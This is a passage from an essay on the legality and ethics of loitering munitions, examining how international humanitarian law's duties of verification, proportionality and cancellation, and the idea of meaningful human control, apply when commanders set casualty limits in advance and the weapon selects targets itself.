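The Harpy's share is small because it recognises a target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar signal. The SPICE-250 has to rely on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and the two can be only weakly related, as with the neural network that identified vehicles from the ground around them. Sari notes that if the bomb also adjusted its profiles in flight, it would start to change the legal category that people had approved.

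In both cases the specific target can be identified only after launch, because before then there is no object to confirm. Sari concludes that people cannot complete verification when they activate the weapon, and so cannot complete the duties that depend on it, including judging proportionality, minimising harm and choosing the least harmful of several similar targets.

Sari therefore argues that the ICRC faces a dilemma. If humans must make every legal determination, and one of those determinations can only be made after launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. The alternative is to accept that machines may carry out part of the legal assessment.

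The ICRC could partly answer this by classing the matching of a signal against a library as a technical task, which it already allows machines to perform. The human would then make the legal determination that the matching is good enough for the given area and hour. Sari objects that nobody can clearly separate the technical from the legal here, because gathering and checking information are part of the legal duty. That seems right, but it makes the ICRC's position hard to apply rather than self-contradictory.

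The munition in the desert example may not count as autonomous under the Geneva draft, which excludes weapons whose particular targets people have already picked out. A commander who sends the munition after three identified vehicles has arguably done that. The ICRC's test is therefore easiest to pass when people have left the weapon the least to select.

#### Does the treaty reserve these duties for people?

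Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to mean people. Sari argues that the article leaves them free to choose their instruments, and that the French version, unlike the English and Spanish ones, does not limit the phrase to natural persons. The French wording is weak support, since the diplomats who negotiated the protocol in the 1970s were unlikely to have had software in mind.

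States disagree about whether humans must judge the lawfulness of civilian harm themselves. Boulanin and colleagues describe one camp that sees the law as written for human decision-makers and another that cares mainly about reducing unlawful harm, whoever or whatever makes the assessment. A third position holds that only people bear the legal duties but that they may rely on machines, and perhaps should when machines would do less harm. In 2019 the Geneva experts agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but did not settle how much of the assessment a human has to perform.

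Sari argues that commanders must do "everything feasible" to verify a target. If a person could do part of the job with more confidence than the machine, the law generally requires that person's involvement, unless it would slow the attack so much that the military advantage practically disappeared. In that case, a commander could leave all four parts to the weapon if it could verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm.

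It is also unsettled how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. A munition set to strike at 60 per cent confidence might meet Norway's standard but would probably fail France's. Sari thinks there is no fixed threshold, because the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. That is sensible advice for an officer, but an engineer still has to program a specific threshold into the software.

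### Three options after the weapon has found a target

If the question of proportionality arises only once the weapon has chosen its target, a person or a program has to deal with it then. Sari sets out three options, each with a substantial drawback.

The munition can **return the decision to a human** by sending its images to an officer, who judges whether the harm would be excessive. This keeps the value judgement with a person, but it slows the attack and needs a working link. If the officer has to approve each strike, this option is hard to distinguish from strike-by-strike approval, which jamming defeats.

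Letting the machine assess proportionality keeps the speed and needs no communications link. But Sari writes that nearly everyone agrees that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that present AI cannot make the contextual value judgements involved. The Amsterdam researchers' formulas don't remove this problem, because people still have to supply the threshold for "excessive" harm and the scores for harm and advantage.

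One option is to design the weapon to disengage at any sign of collateral harm. No one then has to judge in advance whether such harm would be lawful. But as with the simplest abort design, the weapon becomes much less useful, especially on land, where some civilian property is nearly always nearby.

A ceiling of two expected deaths falls between assessment by machine and automatic disengagement. The weapon forecasts the harm, but a person has decided beforehand how much is acceptable. On Sari's reading, that decision may not count as the proportionality judgement, because the person made it before there was a target.

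The two readings may differ little in practice for a weapon like the Harpy. It cannot detect bystanders, so it can neither assess the harm to them nor abort an attack because of them, and its radio receiver produces no image to send to an officer. Its users can comply only by choosing an area where no civilians or civilian property are at risk, so that there is no civilian harm to weigh. The ICRC would limit them to the same areas. The disagreement matters more for future weapons that can detect a bus and respond, for example by aborting the attack.

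### Setting the acceptable harm beforehand

Some military lawyers think the problem is less serious than it looks, because people can judge in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. They do so first when they program a limit for each type of target, and the commander does so again when deciding whether to launch the weapon into a particular area. The weapon only applies the limit, much as a pilot follows rules of engagement. If the limit allows one civilian death in an attack on a tank, and the commander thinks even one would be too many at that stage of the war, the commander does not launch the weapon.

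On this view, the law requires a reasonable decision, not a perfect one, and a machine does not need to understand military advantage. The argument is sound on these points. But its defenders also accept that the limit on civilian harm must be either very low or adjustable, because the value of a target depends on the situation. A commander could lower the limit by radio after hearing that refugees had entered the area. A munition out of contact cannot receive that message, so its limit must be very low from the start. The defenders also accept that a launch becomes harder to justify the longer the weapon operates after its last human input.

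#### Amoroso's objection to loitering

Daniele Amoroso takes a stricter view. In a passage that Sari quotes, Amoroso accepts an advance calculation of civilian harm only for weapons that cannot loiter and that carry out deliberate missions, meaning attacks planned against targets already known to be there. Such weapons arrive soon after launch at a place that staff have studied, while a loitering weapon may arrive hours later at one they haven't.

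This objection is strong against the newer Harpy, which can circle for nine hours. It is weaker against an artillery shell like BONUS, whose warheads also find their own targets but search for only seconds. Loitering seems to matter only as a proxy for how much can change between the judgement and the strike. Less can change while a munition loiters for five minutes over an empty training ground than while a cruise missile flies for two hours towards a city.

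#### Zając's three solutions

Zając writes about ethics rather than law but uses the legal wording of the rule. His solutions depend on separating three tasks: forecasting the harm, valuing the advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that software can do the forecasting and that people can sometimes do the other two tasks hours or even days ahead.

One solution, already described, is to operate only where any civilian harm would be negligible. Another applies to strikes on a particular target chosen by senior officers. The officers decide how much civilian harm the target would justify, and the weapon calls off the strike if it forecasts more. Zając points out that pilots already work under such instructions, and that software has no desire for the mission to succeed that could bias its forecast. This arrangement is close to the case Amoroso accepts.

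The "price tags" for classes of hardware are more controversial. Commanders would decide every few days how many civilian lives a generic tank was worth on their part of the front. Amoroso objects that this reduces proportionality to arithmetic and neglects, among other things, indirect harm. Markus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment.

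Zając answers Wagner that if an hour's notice were always too long, armies could not use artillery or torpedoes either, since these also take time to arrive. He also argues that nobody needs an exact figure for acceptable harm, because reasonable people agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one usually isn't. To account for indirect harm, staff could load the weapon with a list of power stations, waterworks and hospitals. Zając expects the weapon to be more cautious than a crew, because its limit on civilian harm would reflect only the general benefit of wearing down the enemy's equipment and not any extra local benefit.

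The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, because a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two on its way to a place somebody has chosen. The weapon is more cautious than a crew only if destroying any target it might strike brings at least the general benefit, and destroying the radar with the wrecked launchers brings less. Zając acknowledges similar exceptions, such as abandoned vehicles and enemies about to surrender, and treats strikes on them as mistakes that people also make. That may excuse a commander who had no reason to expect such targets, but it would not satisfy the ICRC if the commander knew that one radar in ten in the sector was already useless. The limit on civilian harm would then have to be low enough for the useless radar, which in practice means setting it near zero and having the weapon abort whenever people are nearby.

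### What counts as one attack?

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that much of the criticism of autonomous weapons is misdirected, because the legal rule of distinction mainly regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. For example, an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a large excavator may be lawful to use where there are no excavators.

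Wood goes further, arguing that the use is not automatically unlawful even if civilian construction vehicles are in the area and may trigger a strike. Its lawfulness depends on how important it is to destroy the enemy's armour, whether a more discriminating weapon is available and how great the danger to civilians is. The ICRC takes the opposite view of a very similar case, in which the weapon is meant for troop carriers. If users can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, the ICRC considers activating the weapon an indiscriminate attack, which no military advantage can justify.

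Wood and the ICRC differ over what counts as an attack. Wood's weighing of civilian harm against military advantage makes sense if the weapon's whole search is one attack on enemy armour, so that a destroyed excavator is incidental damage. According to the ICRC, each time the weapon selects and engages something is a separate attack. The strike on the excavator is then an attack on a civilian object, with no military advantage to weigh against the harm. Wood could reply that a gunner who honestly mistakes an excavator for a tank commits no crime, but unlike the gunner, the weapon's user knew to expect such mistakes. Wood has good grounds for saying that the law has to look at the particular use. The further claim that a user may accept some strikes on civilian vehicles depends on an interpretation of "attack" that states have not agreed on.

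The protocol defines an attack as violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence, but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. A 2019 US working paper, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, argued that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not be an attack.

The answer also affects how much harm a single strike may cause. Several states hold that commanders should assess the military advantage expected from the attack as a whole. Suppose ten munitions are sent to destroy ten radars, and destroying all ten would open a corridor for aircraft. Destroying one radar might not justify three civilian deaths by itself, but it could as part of the operation. The ICRC accepts this reasoning if the strikes together serve to destroy one composite objective, such as an air-defence system. Otherwise the user must justify each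 strike separately. Even when the strikes can be assessed together, if headquarters cancels the air operation after twenty minutes, munitions still searching without a communications link will keep striking for an advantage that no longer exists.

#### When does the attack begin?

The ICRC says an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It cites a landmine treaty that applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. Boulanin and colleagues find the comparison plausible but suggest a possible exception for weapons that start searching only when they reach a distant area. They also consider the view that an attack begins when a person or object is directly endangered. That could be when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a potential target, or when it selects one to strike.

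Either way, a duty applies when no person is there to perform it. If the attack begins at activation, it includes the whole hour of searching, and the duty to cancel or suspend applies throughout, although the commander has no link to the munition. If it begins when the munition selects a vehicle, the duty not to launch a disproportionate attack applies at that moment, when only the munition is present. The ICRC deals with the first problem by demanding that people be able to intervene or, where they can't, that the weapon have a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon. Sari deals with the second by letting machines perform some of the duties.

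### How long an advance judgement stays valid

No treaty limits the time between the human judgement and the attack. The chair of the Geneva experts summarised the discussion in 2020 by saying that human judgement had to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the main view among states is that the gap must be shorter where the surroundings are less predictable and civilians are more likely to be present.

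Zając writes of an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a civilian building may stop being the centre of the enemy's defences within an hour. The British military manual gives the similar example of a headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit moves elsewhere. Britain therefore requires commanders to review target lists constantly.

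The parts of a judgement also go out of date at different rates. An air-defence vehicle will remain military equipment for the whole war, but its importance to the battle may last for hours, and a count of the people around it may hold for only minutes. The whole judgement is good only until the first of these changes. The earlier estimate for the house and the market was 2 casualties by night and 11 by day. If the commander launches the munition half an hour before the market opens and lets it search for an hour, the night estimate is wrong for the second half of the search.

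The commander could make the permission to strike expire when the market opens, even if the munition has fuel left. For changes whose timing can't be known in advance, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of a column of refugees, the commander can only shorten the search or keep a communication link to the munition open.

If the munition aborts its dive at minute forty and resumes searching, it is unclear whether it has suspended one attack or ended it and begun another. Boulanin and colleagues note that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, whereas a suspended one may not. If every retry were a new attack, a munition out of contact could lawfully try again only if its user had assessed the retry in advance or a machine could make the assessment. If retries instead counted as part of the original attack, a single judgement could cover any number of them, though an expiry time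 would at least prevent it from covering a whole day.

### Can an onboard abort fulfil the duty to cancel?

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but the treaty does not specify who must act. Sari's reasoning about verification extends to this duty. The test is whether the machine performs the task to the standard the law demands of people, regardless of what it is made of.

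The ICRC disagrees, saying that a technical feature does not "in and of itself" fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Under this wording, an abort could still count as one precaution among several.

Some states infer from the duty to cancel an attack that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. Others object that this could make ordinary fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, since nobody can recall those either. They add that existing air-defence systems may sometimes be better than people at taking precautions. This is a good objection to requiring supervision for every weapon, but it is weaker for loitering munitions, because a fire-and-forget missile normally flies to a target that a person has already chosen.

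"Apparent" is even harder to interpret. Suppose the munition's camera registers a crowd, the software misreads it and the strike goes ahead. If a fact can become apparent only to a person, nobody breached the duty to cancel, and a commander could escape that duty by using a weapon that never reports back. Wood notes that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, which might seem to help such a commander. The ICRC closes much of this gap through the other precautions. It argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon, and that the law may require the commander to use that other weapon.

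An onboard abort can also affect the commander's legal judgment before launch. If it reliably prevents strikes near buses, the commander no longer has to justify those strikes, even under the ICRC's test. But if it misses one breach in ten, any of those strikes could still happen. If "any and all possible strikes" is read literally, the commander would have to justify them as if there were no abort. If the test covers only what is reasonably foreseeable, the commander could give the abort some weight, but would need to know its miss rate and how often buses pass.

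The ability to abort has the clearest legal value when a commander can choose between weapons. If two munitions would achieve the same military result and only one can break off its attack near civilians, the duty to choose the means that minimises civilian harm favours that one. By the same reasoning, the ICRC says, the law may in some circumstances require a commander to choose a weapon that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop.

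## Does a limit set in advance amount to meaningful human control?

Even if the loitering munition's strike is lawful, many governments and campaigners would still ask whether a person controlled it. Supporters of limits set in advance say yes, because a commander chose the target type, the area, the hour and the limit on deaths. Opponents say the commander controlled only the conditions for an attack, since the munition found the vehicle and nobody approved the strike on it.

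### Where the term came from

The non-profit Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, although Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), trace it to an article on robotic warfare from about ten years earlier. Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, its original report named three elements of such control: information, action and accountability. Attack planners need to know about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why "any specific object" has come up as a target. A human operator must then start the attack with a positive action.

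The commander who launches the munition takes a positive action but cannot know why a specific object is a target, because no specific target has been selected at launch. Read literally, the 2013 version rules out most control through limits set in advance.

Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes wrote a fuller account, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), for diplomats in Geneva. They start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" mainly marks what governments still have to define.

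The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the term spread, but it was also a drawback. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) observed that the idea had broad support but no agreed meaning.

### The munition against four requirements

Roff and Moyes list four key elements of control. The table applies them to the munition.

| Requirement | What the commander can have at launch | What is missing after launch |
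|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Test results, a fixed target profile, a small area and a short search | A way to ask the munition why it is about to strike |
| Accurate information about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings | Training, a briefing and a recent survey of the area | Knowledge of which vehicle it has found and who is nearby |
| Timely human action and potential for timely intervention | A launch while the survey is still accurate | A person who can intervene |
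| Accountability to a certain standard | A named person who set the limits and launched the weapon | Often, a record of what the munition detected |

On the third requirement, Roff and Moyes write that timely intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An onboard abort could count under that wording. But they also say that the key is for people to be able to intervene, and for others to be able to identify and hold to account anyone who fails to. Nobody can hold abort software to account, so an onboard abort meets the requirement only in part.

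Each element can also be met to a greater or lesser degree, making control stronger or weaker. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat control as varying with the setting and the abilities of the people and machines available. Even with the same software, a five-minute search over a freshly surveyed desert would meet the first two elements fairly well, while an hour's search over a road network would meet them badly.

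### The case for control by plan

Commanders have long controlled force through orders and plans. An artillery commander may approve a list of targets the night before the guns fire, and generals rarely watch individual shots. The Dutch government has argued on similar grounds that commanders can exercise meaningful control over autonomous weapons at the planning stage.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests thinking about command instead of control, because a commander can be responsible for a force without directing it constantly. People can feel responsible for results that come much later, as someone who plants a garden does for the harvest six months on.

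Devitt's proposal is an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander would prepare one before sending a weapon where people cannot intervene. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and experienced operators. They gather information about the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather, and build a simulated battlefield.
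2. They run the weapon through many scenarios, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow each decision.
3. They use the results to set the weapon's permitted actions and the conditions that trigger them, then check that it has received and correctly interpreted its orders.
4. The commander signs the directive. More senior commanders study its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
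5. The weapon records what it does and hands over the record when communications return. Staff use it to improve the next directive.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive. It would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may perform and the legal rules that apply. It would state the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, which functions the manufacturer is responsible for, and which behaviour the commander has authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and record-keeping.

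For the munition, such a directive could explain that the limit is two deaths because friendly troops must cross the river that night. This would be better than a number alone, because an investigator could judge whether the reason was good and another officer could see that the limit should lapse once the troops were across. But the last step would often fail because the munition destroys its recordings when it strikes.

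Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent for these limits, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt argues, however, that militaries can restrict a weapon to functions they can plan for, and that a weapon, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement. The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because a patient decides about their own body, whereas a commander accepts risks on behalf of people who have not agreed to them, such as bus passengers.

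Human subordinates can also depart from a plan that no longer makes sense and work out a better one, whereas the munition can abort but not replan. One of Devitt's examples is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should state the justification and say who is responsible. Devitt does not claim to settle whether a directive amounts to meaningful human control.

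#### Kwik's five criteria

Jonathan Kwik, one of the Amsterdam researchers behind the formal model of the legal tests, collected proposals on meaningful human control that governments, campaigners and scholars had published between 2013 and 2021. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) arranges their common elements in the order a commander would deal with them.

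- **Awareness:** the commander understands the weapon, its surroundings and how the two will affect each other, including through enemy countermeasures.
- **Weaponeering:** the commander decides whether to use this weapon at all, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control.
- **Context control:** the commander restricts the weapon's tasks, targets, area and time, or clears civilians from the area.
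- **Predictability:** the commander can foresee the likely effects, as a result of the earlier steps.
- **Accountability:** others can fairly hold the commander responsible, because the commander knew enough and made the choices that led to the result.

Pre-approved limits are a form of context control. They can also partly make up for weak awareness. A commander who finds a weapon's software hard to understand should give the weapon a smaller area and less time to operate in. In the same sequence, Devitt's directive would serve as a written record of the first three steps.

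The criteria do not settle whether a live link to a human operator is compulsory, which is the main disagreement and the question that matters most for a munition out of contact. Kwik lists such a link as another form of context control but leaves the question open because some sources insist on a link and others firmly reject it. Kwik looked for what the proposals had in common, and that method could not decide a point on which they contradict each other.

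### The case that it controls only a category

The main objection to relying on limits set in advance is that people must control each attack. Roff and Moyes argue that people have a duty to take precautions in each attack, at the tactical level of war, so a general's order to destroy the enemy's air defences cannot provide the control required. A weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a person makes a new legal judgement and orders it to. Otherwise, they fear, autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one approval covers a whole campaign.

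They also accept that the boundaries of an attack are unsettled, so the munition's single strike might count as one attack. That would be much harder to argue for a drone that spent a day hunting vehicles across a province.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) compares autonomous weapons with landmines. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that go off when a person comes near or touches them, but it allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation. The munition is more like the prohibited kind, because the target sets off the attack by matching a profile. The comparison is imperfect because a mine can wait for decades, whereas the munition searches for an hour and its profile excludes far more than a mine's trigger does. But in both cases the person who activates the weapon doesn't choose the victim or the moment.

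A commander who authorises strikes on "any air-defence vehicle in this valley" approves a category of targets rather than each strike. How much this matters depends on how alike the targets are. In the earlier desert example, approving the category is practically the same as approving a strike on each of the three surveyed vehicles. But if the vehicles differ in importance, or one may be beside a bus, the commander has approved strikes without considering the differences that ought to determine whether to strike.

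#### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale that they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Human control decreases from level 1 to level 5.

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
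5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

The munition is at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the human is really the one choosing the target. The scale doesn't measure how tight those limits are, so a weapon searching empty sea for five minutes and one searching a city for nine hours are both at level 5.

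They accept that control at the planning stage has some value when staff already know the target and its location. Even then, they want a person to confirm before the strike that nothing important has changed (level 3). They argue that where civilians are present, relying on planning alone separates a state's duty of care from its ability to influence what happens.

#### Three roles for a human

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive these demands from three roles that human control must fill: it has to act as a fail-safe, allow others to assign responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

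An onboard abort can serve as a partial fail-safe because it can react faster than any supervisor and works without a radio link. But it is part of the weapon whose failures it is supposed to catch. If the camera doesn't show the passengers, both the targeting software and the civilian check will miss them, and the munition has no independent fail-safe. A person with another source of information, such as a report that a bus has broken down nearby, might still prevent the strike.

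The abort software cannot be held responsible, because a court cannot punish it. At most, the software can keep a record that helps investigators work out which people were at fault.

The munition cannot be a moral agent, because it compares a forecast with a threshold and does not judge whether the target is worth two lives. Defenders of preset limits can reply that a moral agent, the commander, made the decision by setting the threshold and launching the munition. That reply is reasonable for a strike on one of three known vehicles, but less convincing when the munition picks a vehicle the commander never knew about, in a place the commander never considered.

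Keeping a person involved until the last moment does not guarantee that anyone fills these roles well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and relied on a misleading symbol on a screen. A commander who spent days preparing a directive might exercise more judgement than that crew could. This is the best argument for limits set in advance, and it fits Roff and Moyes's premise that pressing a button is not enough for meaningful human control. But it does not show that planning can replace intervention when both are possible.

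### Who answers for a missed abort?

Suppose the munition strikes the air-defence vehicle beside a full bus and six passengers die. The limit was two expected deaths, so the munition should have aborted. The strike may still have been lawful, because the commander may have set a limit stricter than proportionality required. If the strike was unlawful, responsibility could fall on the commander, the developer or the state.

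The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Kwik argues that a commander who understood the weapon and its surroundings but still made a reckless choice had the necessary knowledge and caused the violation. A commander who knew that buses used the road and that the onboard abort missed one breach in ten would have little basis for blaming the software.

The rules on command responsibility fit poorly because they cover commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a munition cannot commit a crime. Roff and Moyes would treat the weapon as a tool and hold the commander responsible for using it. If existing rules prove insufficient, they suggest adapting ideas such as recklessness, dereliction of duty or strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

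A developer might have hidden a bad test result or changed the abort threshold without telling anyone. Developers know the software best, but they work far from the battlefield and perhaps years before the strike, so Kwik expects courts to consider their involvement too distant. If the directive recorded the manufacturer's stated miss rate, a commander could show that the figure was false. Without such a record, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the event. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

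The state that chose, tested and deployed the weapon can owe compensation for violations under Additional Protocol I, even if no one has been convicted of a crime. Compensation matters to bereaved families, but it does not identify or punish a guilty person. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want to preserve individual criminal responsibility.

The hardest case is one in which everyone behaved reasonably. For example, the commander may have surveyed the area and the developer may have reported the miss rate honestly, but a bus took an unusual detour. Kwik writes that accountability "follows naturally" if the commander has carried out the earlier steps. This is true in the sense that someone can explain the decision, but commanders deserve less blame the more carefully they followed the steps.

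Wars fought entirely by people also produce deaths for which nobody is criminally guilty, but with autonomous weapons the state can calculate some of these deaths beforehand. In the earlier example, 1,000 attack runs in the quiet area led to five breaches. If a different commander had ordered each run, each commander could truthfully have said that a breach was very unlikely. The officials who approved the weapon for all 1,000 runs should have expected about five. This is a strong reason to place more of the responsibility on the state, the only party that sees the total.

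### When a limit becomes a permission

Critics of numerical casualty limits, including those Israel used in Gaza, worry that officers come to treat them as permission to cause that many casualties. In an autonomous weapon, a casualty limit permits every strike that falls below it unless designers add other conditions, because nobody judges those strikes individually.

The total number of expected deaths allowed grows with the number of weapons. Ten munitions with a ceiling of two expected deaths each could together reach 20 without any of them breaching its limit. If the commander would accept only five in total, each munition would need a ceiling of 0.5. A munition that found an important radar near a small house would then have to abort, even if the other nine had endangered nobody, because munitions out of contact cannot transfer their unused allowance to one another.

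Defenders can answer that a ceiling is only one of several limits. The commander can also launch fewer munitions, exclude less valuable targets or set the ceiling at zero. Human approval can become routine, as it seems to have done for high-casualty strikes in Iraq, whereas a munition applies its ceiling without exception. These replies show that a strict limit can restrain a force better than a lenient officer can, but they do not answer the objection when the limit itself is lenient.

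### Restraint that the law does not require

A related objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons can follow the law at least as well as soldiers, but still object because of the worry, described earlier, that such weapons would never spare a lawful target.

They draw on George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot him, partly because of the trousers, although doing so would have been lawful.

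Shany and Shereshevsky value Orwell's freedom to act either way, not only his kindness. As long as a person makes the final decision, the attacker keeps some freedom from the role that war imposes, and the target can hope to be spared for any reason or none. They connect this to human dignity, which in their view includes the belief that the end of one's life has not already been decided.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller answers arguments from compassion by saying that critics must also count the soldiers who show no compassion and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky partly avoid this reply by defending choice itself. But then it is unclear why an unpredictable chance of mercy should be worth more than a reliable rule that spares more people.

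Distance is another difficulty for the objection, because an artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people it fires at. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish the programmers of an autonomous weapon from a soldier who relies on coordinates from a remote command centre. One answer is that the gun crew can still refuse to fire. The objection is also much weaker when the target is an unoccupied radar, although the vehicle in the example probably has a crew.

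The best reply is that commanders can build restraint into the limits. They could program the munition to ignore vehicles that are driving away from the front, or to stop searching once enough radars are out of action. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon with these limits would weaken their argument, though they add that its mercy would also be scripted. Scripted mercy would still be far better than none for the passengers or the crew. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs, however, that states plan to build such a weapon.

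They find no explicit rule in international humanitarian law that requires meaningful human control. They look for support in that law's general principle of humanity and, more hopefully, in human rights law, but they do not claim that existing law clearly requires such control.

### How much of the dispute is about definition?

Shany and Shereshevsky distinguish a broad and a narrow meaning of human control. In the broad sense, it can include any human involvement with a weapon, such as designing it or deciding to deploy it. In the narrow sense, which they adopt, an operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement.

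A munition out of contact meets the broad definition of control and fails the narrow one, whatever its miss rate, its search area or the quality of the commander's planning. A treaty that required control in the narrow sense would therefore ban every unsupervised autonomous weapon, including one searching an empty stretch of sea.

Human Rights Watch opposes killer robots, which it defines as systems that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Its proposed treaty would ban weapons that by their nature lack such control, as well as those that use sensor data to target people. Other weapons that select targets from sensor data would remain legal if their users maintained meaningful control. So two governments could both promise to ban killer robots and still disagree about whether the munition is one.

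Even with a shared definition, people would still disagree about whether a person must judge each strike and how much risk to bystanders is tolerable. But negotiators could still agree on particular cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a salvo at one identified line of tanks because a person has in effect chosen the targets, and a supporter of planning would accept it because the limits are tight. By restricting targets, time and area, a treaty could permit that attack and prohibit an hour's unsupervised search along a bus route, without saying whether either counts as meaningful human control.
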